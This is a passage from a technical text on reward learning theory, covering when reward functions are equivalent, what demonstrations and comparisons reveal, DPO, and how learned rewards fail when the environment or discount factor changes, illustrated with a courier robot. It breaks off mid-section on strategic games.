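The loop makes a good check because the agent's only real decision there is at B. A bonus of 4 for reaching B isn't potential shaping, but it keeps the ordering, so the theorem implies that it must be some combination of the permitted changes. Multiplying the original rewards by about 0.053, then shaping them with potentials of −21.05 at A and −18.95 at B, gives exactly 4 for reaching B, 0 for going back and 20 for the goal. Doing the same for the bonus of 9 requires multiplying by −1.13. The agent circles because the negative sign reverses the ordering.

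Skalse and Abate also count how many dimensions of a reward function these changes affect. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. Successor redistribution accounts for 360 dimensions and potential shaping for another 10. The remaining 30, three per state, are enough to specify how much better each action is than one reference action. Scaling removes one more. Most of the 400 dimensions therefore have no effect on how policies compare in that one environment.

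For the courier, the four rewards matter only through two differences. Under R1, the stairs beat the ramp by 1, and the ramp beats waiting by 5. Scaling can change both differences, but not their ratio. A reward function therefore has the same ordering as R1 exactly when the stairs beat the ramp by some positive amount and the ramp beats waiting by five times that amount. The earlier proxy, which gave 1 for a stairs delivery and 0.5 for a ramp delivery, has differences of 0.3 and 0.5. It gets the best action right but makes the ramp look much less valuable relative to waiting than it is.

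Skalse and Abate show that if every state is reachable, the distribution over starting states does not affect whether two reward functions give the same ordering of policies.

### When only the best policy is the same

A designer who is sure of reaching an optimal policy can ignore how the reward function ranks the rest, and many more reward functions then become acceptable. Skalse and Abate describe them with optimality-preserving transformations. R₂ is an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is a function ψ that gives each state a number such that

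E[R₂(s, a, s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁.

To construct a reward function that meets this definition, we can choose any numbers as the new state values. We then set the reward for each optimal action so that the reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals the value of the current state. For every other action, we set the reward low enough that this sum is less than the current state's value.

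By the theorem, two reward functions have the same optimal policies in a given environment if and only if they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation. The condition makes ψ(s) the maximum over actions of E[R₂(s, a, s') + γψ(s')] in every state. This is the Bellman equation for V*, which has only one solution, so ψ is the optimal value function for R₂. The actions that attain the maximum are therefore optimal for R₂, and they are the same actions that are optimal for R₁. Conversely, if R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function for R₂ satisfies the condition on ψ.

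Let R3 keep R1's rewards for the stairs, but give 0 for the ramp and 5 for waiting. With ψ = 6 at the entrance and 0 once the job is over, the stairs reach equality and the other two actions fall short, so R3 has the same optimal policy as R1. But R3 orders the other two actions wrongly, ranking waiting well above delivering by the ramp. A robot that is slightly suboptimal under R3 may therefore hardly ever deliver anything.

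A small change in reward is also much less likely to change the best policy than the ordering of policies. If R1's reward for a ramp delivery rises from 5 to 5.1, always taking the ramp no longer ties with taking the stairs five times in six and otherwise waiting. This changes the ordering, even though taking the stairs is still best. Almost any small error in a learned reward function will change how some policies are ordered. But when each state has a single best action, a small enough error never changes the optimal policy. How much harm such errors do is a separate question, which requires a measure of distance between reward functions.

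The definition here requires R₁ and R₂ to have the same set of optimal policies, so if two actions tie for best under R₁, they must also tie for best under R₂. This is stricter than necessary for someone who needs only one policy that is optimal under R₁, since R₂ could then break the tie.

### Policies that are only softly optimal

Many systems use policies that aren't meant to be exactly optimal. Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy policies, for example, take every action with some probability. Skalse and Abate show that for both kinds, two reward functions lead to the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and successor redistribution. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant can therefore change these policies, even though it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

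Successor redistribution doesn't change any Q-value, so it can't affect a policy that depends on the reward only through Q. Potential shaping lowers all the Q-values in a state by the same Φ(s), which doesn't change a Boltzmann policy because that policy depends only on the differences between them. With maximum causal entropy, lowering every Q-value in a state by Φ(s) also lowers the state's value by Φ(s), so potential shaping doesn't change that policy either.

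No other change to the reward function preserves the Boltzmann-rational policy. The logarithms of that policy's action probabilities determine how far each action falls short of the best one, and therefore its optimal advantage. The optimal advantage function is the reward function after shaping and redistribution, so two reward functions with the same optimal advantages can differ only by shaping and redistribution.

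Here is what a Boltzmann-rational courier with β = 1 does under four reward functions, and how well it scores by R1:

| Reward function | Stairs | Ramp | Wait | Expected return under R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 73% | 27% | 0.2% | 5.7 |
| R2 | 73% | 27% | 0.2% | 5.7 |
| R1, doubled | 88% | 12% | under 0.001% | 5.9 |
| R3 | 73% | 0.2% | 27% | 4.4 |

Doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, and makes the courier more reliable. With R3, the courier takes the stairs just as often as before, but when it doesn't, it nearly always waits, because R3 wrongly ranks waiting second. Its regret under R1 rises from about 0.3 to 1.6, even though R1 and R3 have the same optimal policy.

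Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result for entropy-trained policies to environments with infinitely many states and actions, such as the joint angles and motor forces of a robot arm. They consider tasks of fixed length, with potentials that may change from step to step. Their rewards don't depend on the next state, so successor redistribution doesn't arise. They also give a way to recognise a harmless addition to the reward. An addition is harmless if, were it the only reward, all actions in any given state would be equally good, whatever policy the agent followed afterwards.

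If the comparison covers only the trajectories that the policy produces, the added reward can also take any value on events with probability zero. With finitely many actions, this exception applies only to states that the agent can never reach, because a softened policy gives every action a positive probability.

### Language models with a reference model

Training a language model on human feedback usually produces a softly optimal policy too, because of the penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref. For a single prompt x, the policy π maximises

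E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where β is now the weight of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and the sum runs over all possible responses. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Its probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled to add up to 1.

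Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives the better answer with probability e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73. Doubling both rewards raises this probability to 0.88. Adding 100 to both original rewards leaves it at 0.73, because the extra factor of e¹⁰⁰ also appears in Z(x) and cancels.

Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if f varies widely between prompts. This is another case of potential shaping. The prompt is the state, the whole response is one action, and the task then ends, so only the prompt's potential can be chosen freely. Scaling the reward, however, changes the optimal policy unless β is scaled by the same factor.

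The optimal policy also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gave the better answer only 10% of the time, the optimal policy would give it 23% of the time with rewards of 1 and 0, and 45% of the time with rewards of 2 and 0. In both cases, the optimal policy would give the lower-reward answer more often.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes use of this equivalence. Solving the formula for the reward gives

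r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term would be hopeless to compute, since it involves every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model predicts people's comparisons from the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term drops out. Write y⁺ for the response that the person preferred and y⁻ for the other one. The loss for that comparison is then

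−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Everything in it is a probability that a language model can calculate, so the developer needs no reward model.

DPO can still represent every reward function, up to a function of the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. If we group reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt into classes, each class contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), the one for which Z(x) = 1. Choosing a policy is therefore the same as choosing a class. For the two answers above, the member with Z(x) = 1 gives rewards of 0.38 and −0.62 instead of 1 and 0.

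Since scaling matters, DPO needs a scale for the reward, which it gets from the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, a difference of 1 in reward means that people pick the better answer 73% of the time. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the trained policy also gives the better answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would do so 99.995% of the time. If annotators were hurried and made noisier choices, the implied rewards would shrink and the policy would stay closer to the reference model, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

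*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant that accounts for how a language model writes its response, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The variant gives a reward to each partial response and applies the Bradley-Terry model at every position, so the loss is a sum of many small comparisons instead of one comparison between totals. Two reward functions are then equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt and the text so far, because such a function adds the same amount to every candidate for the next token.

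That equivalence is safe only because their model treats each token as a separate decision. Suppose we add 5 to the reward of the second token in every response that begins with "Yes". All the candidates for the second token gain equally, so a token-by-token model doesn't change. But the total reward of these responses rises by 5, so a policy that maximises the total, with β = 1, would multiply its odds of starting with "Yes" by e⁵, or about 148. Potential shaping would prevent this by subtracting 5 from the reward for "Yes".

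## Which data determine a reward function well enough to use it?

A courier's operator who always makes the best choice takes the stairs under both R1 and R3, although R3 ranks waiting above a delivery by the ramp. No number of demonstrations is therefore enough to tell the two reward functions apart. Either will do if a robot only needs the best policy, but it needs the right one if it may end up with its second choice. Whether the data are good enough thus depends on what the reward function is for, and Skalse and colleagues give a precise test for this.

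Let f(R) be the data that people with reward function R would produce if we could collect an unlimited amount. This is a policy for demonstrations, and the probability of each answer to each question for comparisons. Let g(R) be whatever we want to compute from R, such as the set of optimal policies or the policy ordering.

The ambiguity of f is the way it divides reward functions into groups, with R₁ and R₂ in the same group when f(R₁) = f(R₂). The ambiguity tolerance of g is the division that g produces in the same way. The data suffice for the use if, for every pair of reward functions,

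f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

An algorithm that fits the data perfectly may return any reward function in the same group as the true reward. When the condition holds, all the reward functions in the group give the same g, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm returns.

Processing the data can't make it less ambiguous. For example, successor redistribution leaves Q* unchanged, so no algorithm can learn from optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrations whether the operator prefers a delivery by the stairs to a fall.

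### What unlimited data can determine

The table gives the results of Skalse and colleagues for a single, fixed environment. The results assume that the behavioural model is correct, including the value of β. The last two columns cover only states the agent can reach.

| Data | Changes in reward that the data don't reveal | Enough for the best policy? | Enough for the ordering? |
|---|---|---|---|
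| Optimal demonstrations | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping, successor redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Only rewards for impossible steps | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards for unreachable steps | Yes | Yes |
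| Noiseless comparisons of clips | Positive scaling, rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments much more | Not always | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least positive scaling and everything that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories miss | Not always | Not always |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over trajectories | Positive scaling and everything that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories miss | Yes | Yes |

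For optimal demonstrations, the result assumes that when several actions tie for best, the operator takes each of them some of the time. Otherwise an action they never take might be just as good as the one they do, and the all-zero reward fits the demonstrations again. Skalse and colleagues argue that if this assumption is wrong, it does little harm to a robot that needs an optimal policy. The learned reward may exclude some of the best actions, but it won't make a bad action optimal.

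Recordings of an optimal operator also cover only the places where the operator goes. If the ramp leads past a storeroom and the operator always takes the stairs, the recordings fit a wide range of rewards in the storeroom, as long as they aren't high enough to make the ramp the better route. A noisy operator eventually visits every reachable state, so their recordings don't have this gap.

Boltzmann-rational operators reveal more because they sometimes choose worse actions. Under R1, the log probability of taking the stairs is 1 higher than that of taking the ramp and 6 higher than that of waiting, and these two differences determine the whole policy ordering. If we don't know β, both differences are wrong by the same factor, which doesn't change the ordering. Demonstrations that maximise causal entropy determine just as much as Boltzmann-rational ones.

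Noisy comparisons of clips can determine the reward for every possible step. Suppose people compare a one-step clip with an empty clip, whose total reward is zero. If they prefer the one-step clip with probability P, then

R(s, a, s') = (1/β) log [P / (1 − P)].

For a delivery by the ramp, P is 99.3%, which gives a reward of 5. This method needs clips of different lengths, because you can't detect a constant added to every step's reward from clips of equal length.

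Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal the difference between two returns but not how each return is spread over the steps, so they can't detect potential shaping if the potential is the same at every starting state. The potential has to be the same there because people may compare trajectories that begin in different states. People who label language model answers usually compare only answers to the same prompt, so the potential can also differ between prompts without being detected, which is harmless for fine-tuning.

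### Why perfect comparisons can be worse than noisy ones

One might expect people who never make mistakes to provide the best data. For comparisons between definite outcomes, the opposite is true. R1 ranks a delivery by the stairs first (10), then a delivery by the ramp (5), waiting (0) and a fall (−10). Raising the reward for the ramp delivery to 9 keeps this ranking but makes the ramp the best choice:

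| | R1 | R1 with 9 for a ramp delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for taking the stairs | 6 | 6 |
| Reward for taking the ramp | 5 | 9 |
| Best action | Stairs | Ramp |
| How often people without noise prefer a stairs delivery to a ramp delivery | 100% | 100% |
| How often Boltzmann-rational people (β = 1) prefer it | 99.3% | 73.1% |

People who choose without noise give the same answers whether two outcomes are close in value or far apart, however many questions we ask. People whose choices have Boltzmann noise make more mistakes when the outcomes are close in value, so we can infer from their error rate how far apart the values are.

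The problem arises because taking the stairs has a random outcome. If nothing in the environment were random, each fixed choice of actions would produce one trajectory, and a ranking of trajectories would be enough to find the best policy. The ranking still wouldn't determine the order of all policies, because some policies choose actions at random.

Noiseless comparisons sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards as well as their ranks. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with one state and two actions, which earn rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. A clip of the first action taken twice has the same total as a clip of the second action taken once, and only reward functions with the same ratio between the two rewards preserve that tie. The courier earns a reward on only one step, so that example has no smaller rewards to add up.

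The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the form of the noise. If people misread one question in ten, whatever the stakes, they would choose the stairs delivery 90% of the time in both columns of the table, and the comparisons would again fail to reveal the change.

It also depends on a lot of data, because people so rarely choose the worse option when the difference in reward is large. The stairs are the better choice under R1 only because the penalty for a fall is less than 15. But in a few thousand comparisons, probably no one will choose a fall over waiting, whether a fall is worth −10 or −15, so the data can barely distinguish the two penalties.

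Questions about gambles are much more direct. Suppose someone can choose between a guaranteed delivery by the ramp and a climb that succeeds with probability p. Under R1 they are indifferent at p = 75%, since 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−10) = 5. If a ramp delivery is worth 9, they are indifferent at 95%. The real probability is 80%, so climbing is best in the first case and the ramp is best in the second. We can learn this from their answers even if they never make a mistake. This is the idea behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, which Skalse and colleagues use to prove the result for lotteries. But the theory assumes that people judge a gamble by its average value, and Skalse and Abate cite a long line of research finding that people's attitudes to risk don't fit this assumption.

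### Adding a second kind of data

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity about the reward function than using either alone, if each kind can distinguish some pair of reward functions that the other can't.

For example, from Boltzmann-rational demonstrations we can infer that the stairs are better than the ramp by 1 on average and the ramp is better than waiting by 5, but we can't rule out R2, which rewards a fall more than a delivery. Noiseless comparisons rule out R2 but don't reveal the change in the ramp's reward.

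Even together, the demonstrations and comparisons don't determine R1. A reward of 20 for a stairs delivery and −50 for a fall also averages 6 and ranks the outcomes correctly. The comparisons don't help choose a policy in this building, since the demonstrations already determine the ordering. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data have similar ambiguity in a fixed environment, and suggest that demonstrations from several environments would help more.

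### Planning for the worst reward that fits

The test above is pass or fail. If two reward functions fit the data but have different optimal policies, the data fail, even if following the wrong policy would lose almost no reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring that loss instead.

They start from the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the data. Each new piece of feedback removes the reward functions that contradict it. Most existing algorithms then pick one member of the set, more or less arbitrarily, and act as if it were the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

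minimise over policies π: the largest regret of π under any R in the feasible set.

Suppose the feasible set contains only R1 and the version with 9 for a ramp delivery. Picking the wrong one could lead to a regret of 3, because a robot that takes the stairs gets 6 when it could have had 9. Always taking the ramp has a regret of at most 1. The best policy by this rule takes the ramp 75% of the time and the stairs 25%, and has a regret of 0.75 under both candidates.

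A developer can therefore calculate, before the robot does anything, that its regret will be at most 0.75 if the true reward is in the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli call this bound the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. If we knew only that a ramp delivery is worth somewhere between 0 and 10, the bound would be 2.4, and the robot should take the ramp 40% of the time. A developer who finds 2.4 too high knows that they need more feedback.

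The probability of each action must be chosen carefully. In one example, Lazzati and Metelli recommend an equal mixture of two actions. The first action is worth 1 under one candidate reward function and slightly less than 1 under the other. The second is worth 0 under the first candidate and 1 under the other. The equal mixture loses 0.5 if the first candidate is correct, whereas always taking the first action loses almost nothing under either.

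The cautious robot in inverse reward design also planned for the worst case, but it compared raw scores and so needed a reference point. Regret compares each policy with the best one under the same reward function, so it doesn't change when a constant is added to all the courier's rewards. It does change with the scale of the rewards, and because noiseless comparisons can't rule out R1 multiplied by a million, the regrets under that candidate would outweigh all the others. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by requiring every reward to be between 0 and 1, but this limit is an assumption that affects the answer.

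The rule also ignores how plausible each candidate is. Lazzati and Metelli defend this by saying that they have no probabilities for the candidates. Someone who has them, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, could minimise the average regret instead.

Several older methods follow the same pattern. In apprenticeship learning, for example, Abbeel and Ng look for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every possible set of weights. But if the aim is to produce a reward function rather than a policy, the worst-case rule can select a reward outside the feasible set. If the candidates for a ramp delivery are 5 and 9, the reward with the smallest worst-case error is 7.

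How hard the rule is to apply depends on the data and the task. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another. It accepts demonstrations within a known distance of optimal, noiseless comparisons of trajectories, and noiseless comparisons of policies. To compare policies, someone might watch videos of two drivers and say who drives better. For the courier, asking people to compare many trips by the stairs with many trips by the ramp would settle the choice directly.

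Rob-ReL finds the largest and smallest differences in expected return that the feasible set allows and reports the midpoint, so its error is at most half the range. When the algorithm estimates the policies and the environment from samples, the error bound grows by an amount that the user can choose. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, the length of the task and the precision required. The proof assumes that at least one reward function satisfies every piece of feedback by a positive margin.

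In a small demonstration, a simulated person, Alice, had rewards of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for three objects on a road. After six pieces of feedback, the difference in value between two driving policies could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.20, with a maximum error of 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64. But the range included both positive and negative values, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred.

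### When people don't choose as the model assumes

Everything so far assumes that the behavioural model is correct, which it never quite is. Suppose an algorithm assumes that people with reward function R behave as f(R), but they actually behave as h(R). The algorithm looks for a reward function R̂ that explains what it observes:

f(R̂) = h(R), where R is the true reward.

Skalse and Abate call the model robust to this error if every such R̂ is equivalent to R, where "equivalent" can mean having the same optimal policies or the same policy ordering. They also require that the model can explain anything people actually do, and that it would give an equivalent reward function if it were correct. They prove that a model that meets this last requirement is robust to a different behaviour h exactly when, for each R, people behave as the model predicts for some reward function equivalent to R.

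The condition is fairly mild for a Boltzmann model that only has to recover the right optimal policies. People must sometimes take every action, and the actions they take most often in each state must be exactly the best ones. The probabilities can otherwise be anything. Suppose the operator's reward is R1, but they take the stairs 50% of the time, wait 40% and take the ramp 10%. With β = 1, the algorithm infers that the stairs are worth 0.2 more than waiting and 1.6 more than the ramp. It wrongly ranks waiting above the ramp, but a robot that optimises the inferred reward still takes the stairs.

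Systematic mistakes can easily break the condition, as when the operator overestimates the chance of falling and always takes the ramp. An operator who dislikes gambling can mislead the algorithm in the same way.

Recovering the right policy ordering is much harder. A Boltzmann model does this only if people are Boltzmann-rational and the model is wrong only about the noise level β, if anything. If a person has β = 2 and the algorithm assumes β = 1, it infers twice the true rewards, which doesn't change the ordering. β can differ between people, but each person's β must be the same in every state.

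Suppose the operator visits two identical buildings with reward R1 in each. The operator is alert in the first, with β = 2, and tired in the second, with β = 1. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 throughout infers that the stairs beat the ramp by 2 in the first building and by 1 in the second. It still recommends the stairs in both. But if the robot can use the stairs only once, the algorithm recommends using them in the first building, even though the choice of building makes no difference (ignoring discounting).

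The two standard models of noisy choice can lead to different rewards from the same behavior. In the two-corridor example, suppose the single door is worth 6 and each of the ten doors is worth 7. A Boltzmann-rational operator with β = 1 takes the second corridor 73% of the time. A maximum-causal-entropy algorithm would predict a higher rate even if all the doors were equally good, so it infers that each of the ten doors is worth 1.3 less than the single one and sends the robot down the wrong corridor.

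If an algorithm assumes that people act optimally, each pattern of optimal actions corresponds to exactly one group of reward functions with the same optimal policies. When people with some reward function deviate from its pattern in any way, the algorithm either can't fit their behaviour or assigns it to the wrong group. For example, a Boltzmann-rational operator observed for long enough will sometimes take the stairs, sometimes take the ramp and sometimes wait. An algorithm that assumes every observed action is optimal will infer that all three are equally good, so a robot that follows the result may keep waiting and never deliver anything.

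Boltzmann models do better because they use more information than is needed to find an optimal policy, so errors in the extra information, the exact action frequencies, needn't affect the answer. A developer who wants to keep the optimality model can get the same tolerance by recording only the most common action in each state, though this changes the data to fit the model. But Skalse and Abate prove that if a kind of behaviour wouldn't determine the answer under the right model, no wrong model can be used to reliably recover the answer from it either.

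### Behaviour that is only slightly off

These conditions are all or nothing, so one might hope that a model which is nearly right gives a reward function that is nearly right. Skalse and Abate therefore also study small perturbations of the observed policy. For Boltzmann models, no guarantee can cover every reward function, however small the perturbation. To see why, divide all the rewards in R1 by 1,000 and compare the result with its negative:

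| True reward (β = 1) | Stairs | Ramp | Wait | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 / 1,000 | 33.41% | 33.38% | 33.21% | Stairs |
| −R1 / 1,000 | 33.26% | 33.29% | 33.46% | Wait |

The two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders, but the behaviour they produce differs by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Dividing the rewards by a larger number makes this difference as small as we like. The same argument works for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward.

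The argument relies on rewards close to zero, where people choose almost at random. It also depends on how we measure the error in the reward. If we compare their values one by one, the two reward functions in the table are almost identical. Skalse and Abate reject that measure because it does not account for how a reward function ranks policies, and they criticise an earlier study by Hong and colleagues (2023) for using it.

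With rewards as large as those in R1, small errors affect the best policy much less. The operator takes the stairs 73% of the time and the ramp 27%, so the algorithm would still rank the stairs first unless about 23 percentage points moved from the stairs to the ramp. Its estimates for rare actions are more sensitive to small errors. If the operator waits 1.2% of the time instead of 0.2%, and takes the stairs that much less often, the inferred advantage of the stairs over waiting drops from 6 to 4.1.

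## When do reward functions that agreed in training lead to different behaviour?

R2, under which a fall on the stairs earns more than a delivery, ranks every policy exactly as R1 does, as long as one climb in five ends in a fall. But suppose the cleaners have just mopped the stairs. Here is the average reward for climbing as falls become more likely:

| Chance of a fall | Stairs under R1 | Stairs under R2 | Ramp under either |
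|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 25% | 5 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 7.5 | 5 |

Under R1, the courier should switch to the ramp once the chance of a fall passes 25%. Under R2, the stairs become more attractive as the chance of a fall rises. When half the climbs fail, a courier that optimises R2 keeps climbing, and its regret under R1 is 5.

### A slightly different building

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the transition function is τ₁ in training and τ₂ in use. For any true reward function and any choice of average rewards for the actions, there is a reward function that differs from the true one only by successor redistribution under τ₁ and has exactly those averages under τ₂ wherever τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

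The courier example shows why. Under τ₁, a change to the two stairs rewards can't be detected if it keeps 0.8 × delivery + 0.2 × fall the same. For example, we can add x to the reward for a fall and subtract x/4 from the reward for a delivery. But if the chance of a fall becomes p, the same change shifts the average reward for the stairs by 1.25 × (p − 0.2) × x. Unless p is 0.2, we can therefore choose x to give the stairs any average reward.

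Even a smaller change in the environment can lead to different behaviour if x is larger. Suppose the chance of a fall rises from 20% to 21%. Under R1 the stairs are still best, with an average reward of 5.8. A reward function that gives 30 for a stairs delivery and −90 for a fall also averages 6 in the old building, but it averages 4.8 in the new one, so a robot using it takes the ramp.

The result covers all data that depends on the reward only through Q-values, including optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrations. Skalse and Abate conclude that such data from one environment can't guarantee even the right optimal policies in another, even if the two environments differ in only one state. They also show that there are always two reward functions that fit the data but rank the new environment's policies in almost opposite orders. In the courier example, one of these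 has a huge positive x and the other a huge negative x.

Robotics researchers face this problem whenever they learn a reward in a simulator whose physics is slightly inaccurate. If the new environment also contains places the demonstrator could never reach, the learned reward for those places depends mostly on the algorithm's built-in biases.

The same thing can also go wrong if the algorithm is mistaken about the building where the demonstrations took place. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational operator with reward R1 works where one climb in ten fails, so the stairs are worth 8, but the algorithm assumes that one in five fails. To explain how strongly the operator prefers the stairs, it needs 0.8 × delivery + 0.2 × fall = 8. A reward of 10 for a delivery and 0 for a fall fits, but it puts no penalty on falling. In a building where four climbs in ten fail, a robot with this reward values the stairs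 at 6 and takes them, although under R1 they are worth only 2. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard behavioural models is robust to any error about the transition function, whichever environment the robot ends up in.

### A different discount factor

Suppose the courier can hand over a small parcel now for a reward of 6, or fetch a large one and deliver it a step later for 10. The job ends after either delivery. With γ = 0.5, the large parcel is worth 5 at the start, so the small one is better. With γ = 0.9, the large parcel is worth 9, so it is better. A more patient courier should behave differently, so the change of policy isn't a fault in itself.

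The fault appears when we shape the reward. With γ = 0.5, give the depot where the large parcel waits a potential of 10:

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the small parcel | 6 | 6 |
| Go to fetch the large parcel | 0 | 5 |
| Deliver the large parcel | 10 | 0 |
| Value of choosing the large parcel, γ = 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of choosing the large parcel, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 5 |

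No demonstrations by someone with γ = 0.5 can distinguish the two columns. But a robot that uses the shaped reward with γ = 0.9 hands over the small parcel and loses 3.

The shaping rewards for arriving in a state and leaving it cancel only if the agent uses the discount factor they were calculated with. If the potential is large enough, whether positive or negative, even a tiny difference in γ leads to a wrong decision. For example, with a potential of −100 at the depot, raising the agent's γ from 0.5 to 0.51 makes the large parcel look worth 6.1 when it is worth 5.1.

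Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a kind of data can't reveal potential shaping, it can't guarantee the right optimal policies under any other discount factor. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect the next state, because there the discount factor doesn't change which actions are optimal.

Assuming the wrong discount factor for the demonstrator causes similar problems. Suppose the operator has γ = 0.5 and the algorithm assumes 0.9. The operator's choices show that the small parcel beats the large one by 1, so the large one has a present value of 5. If the algorithm also assumes that fetching earns nothing, it infers a reward of 5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 for delivering the large parcel. This is too low because the algorithm underestimates how heavily the operator discounts delayed rewards. It is also less than the small parcel's 6, so the robot will deliver the small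 parcel first when both are waiting at the door.

This error is hard to avoid with real people. Skalse and Abate cite a long line of behavioural research finding that hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and gentler over long ones, describes people better than any fixed γ.

### When the best option is missing

If the stairs are closed, the courier should take the ramp according to R1. R3 has the same optimal policy as R1 while the stairs are open, but it ranks waiting second, so a courier following R3 stays at the entrance and loses 5 as measured by R1.

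A reward function with the same policy ordering as R1 would have been safe when the stairs closed. Every policy that avoids the stairs was already available and earns the same return as before, so the ranking of these policies doesn't change. Even R2 sends the courier up the ramp. But this safety is guaranteed only when options are removed, not when a lift is added or the floor gets wetter.

Failing to find the best policy during training has much the same effect as a closed staircase blocking the best route. The agent follows some other policy, and reward functions with the same optimal policies can rank the others differently. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest preserving the whole ordering of policies, not only the optimal ones, when training might miss the optimum.

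How quickly training improves a policy is a further matter, and getting the order of outcomes right doesn't settle it. Suppose a language model currently gives a correct answer 2% of the time, a partly right one 49% of the time and a wrong one 49% of the time, and the true rewards for these are 1, 0.5 and 0. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the model has one adjustable score per answer, and each small step changes an answer's score in proportion to

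π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

An answer whose reward is close to the average hardly moves. The last column below gives the speed at which the true reward starts to rise, relative to training on the true reward itself:

| Reward model | Correct | Partly right | Wrong | Pairs in the right order | Initial speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Sharp | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.03 |
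| Flawed | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.99 |

The sharp reward model makes no ranking errors, but it assigns nearly the same reward to the two answers that the language model gives 98% of the time, so training on it starts about 30 times more slowly than training on the true reward. Training on the flawed reward model starts almost as fast as training on the true reward, although a long run would end with the language model giving partly right answers.

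In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues (2025) prove in general that training is slow if a reward model's rewards vary little over the answers the policy currently gives, however accurate the reward model is. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore do worse in a limited run than a less accurate one. As with the simulated bird, the best reward also depends on the learner, which here is the language model being trained. If the language model above already gave correct answers 40% of the time, with the rest split evenly, training would initially be about 8% faster with the sharp reward model than with the true reward.

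### When other people respond

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers environments that contain another decision-maker. In its running example, rangers want to know what a poacher is after so that they can plan their patrols. The rangers commit to a patrol policy, and the poacher responds to it. This is a Stackelberg game, with the rangers as leader and the poacher as follower.

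Suppose the rangers spend half their days at a river and half in a forest, and the poacher picks one of the two places each day. The forest is worth 2 to the poacher whether or not the rangers are there. There are two theories about the river:

| Theory | Value of the river, rangers away | Value of the river, rangers present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poacher fears the rangers | 4 | 0 | 2 |
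| The poacher doesn't care about them | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower is Boltzmann-rational about average rewards, so under both theories the poacher goes to the river on half of all days. We can't tell the theories apart, even with years of records from this patrol schedule. But if the rangers guard the river every day, the poacher goes there on about 12% of days under the first theory and still on half of them under the second.

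This is the same problem as the wet stairs, because the patrols are part of the poacher's environment. Here, though, the rangers change the environment themselves. They learn the poacher's reward in order to change their patrols, and once the patrols change, the poacher is no longer in the environment where the rangers learned it.

Bergerault and colleagues measure the harm as the leader's loss from planning with the learned reward instead of the true one. They construct a game in which no method based on responses to a single fixed leader policy can guarantee a small loss with more than 50% probability. This holds for any fixed policy and any number of observed responses.

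Their remedy is to experiment. After a warm-up phase with a planned mix of policies, the leader repeats three steps:

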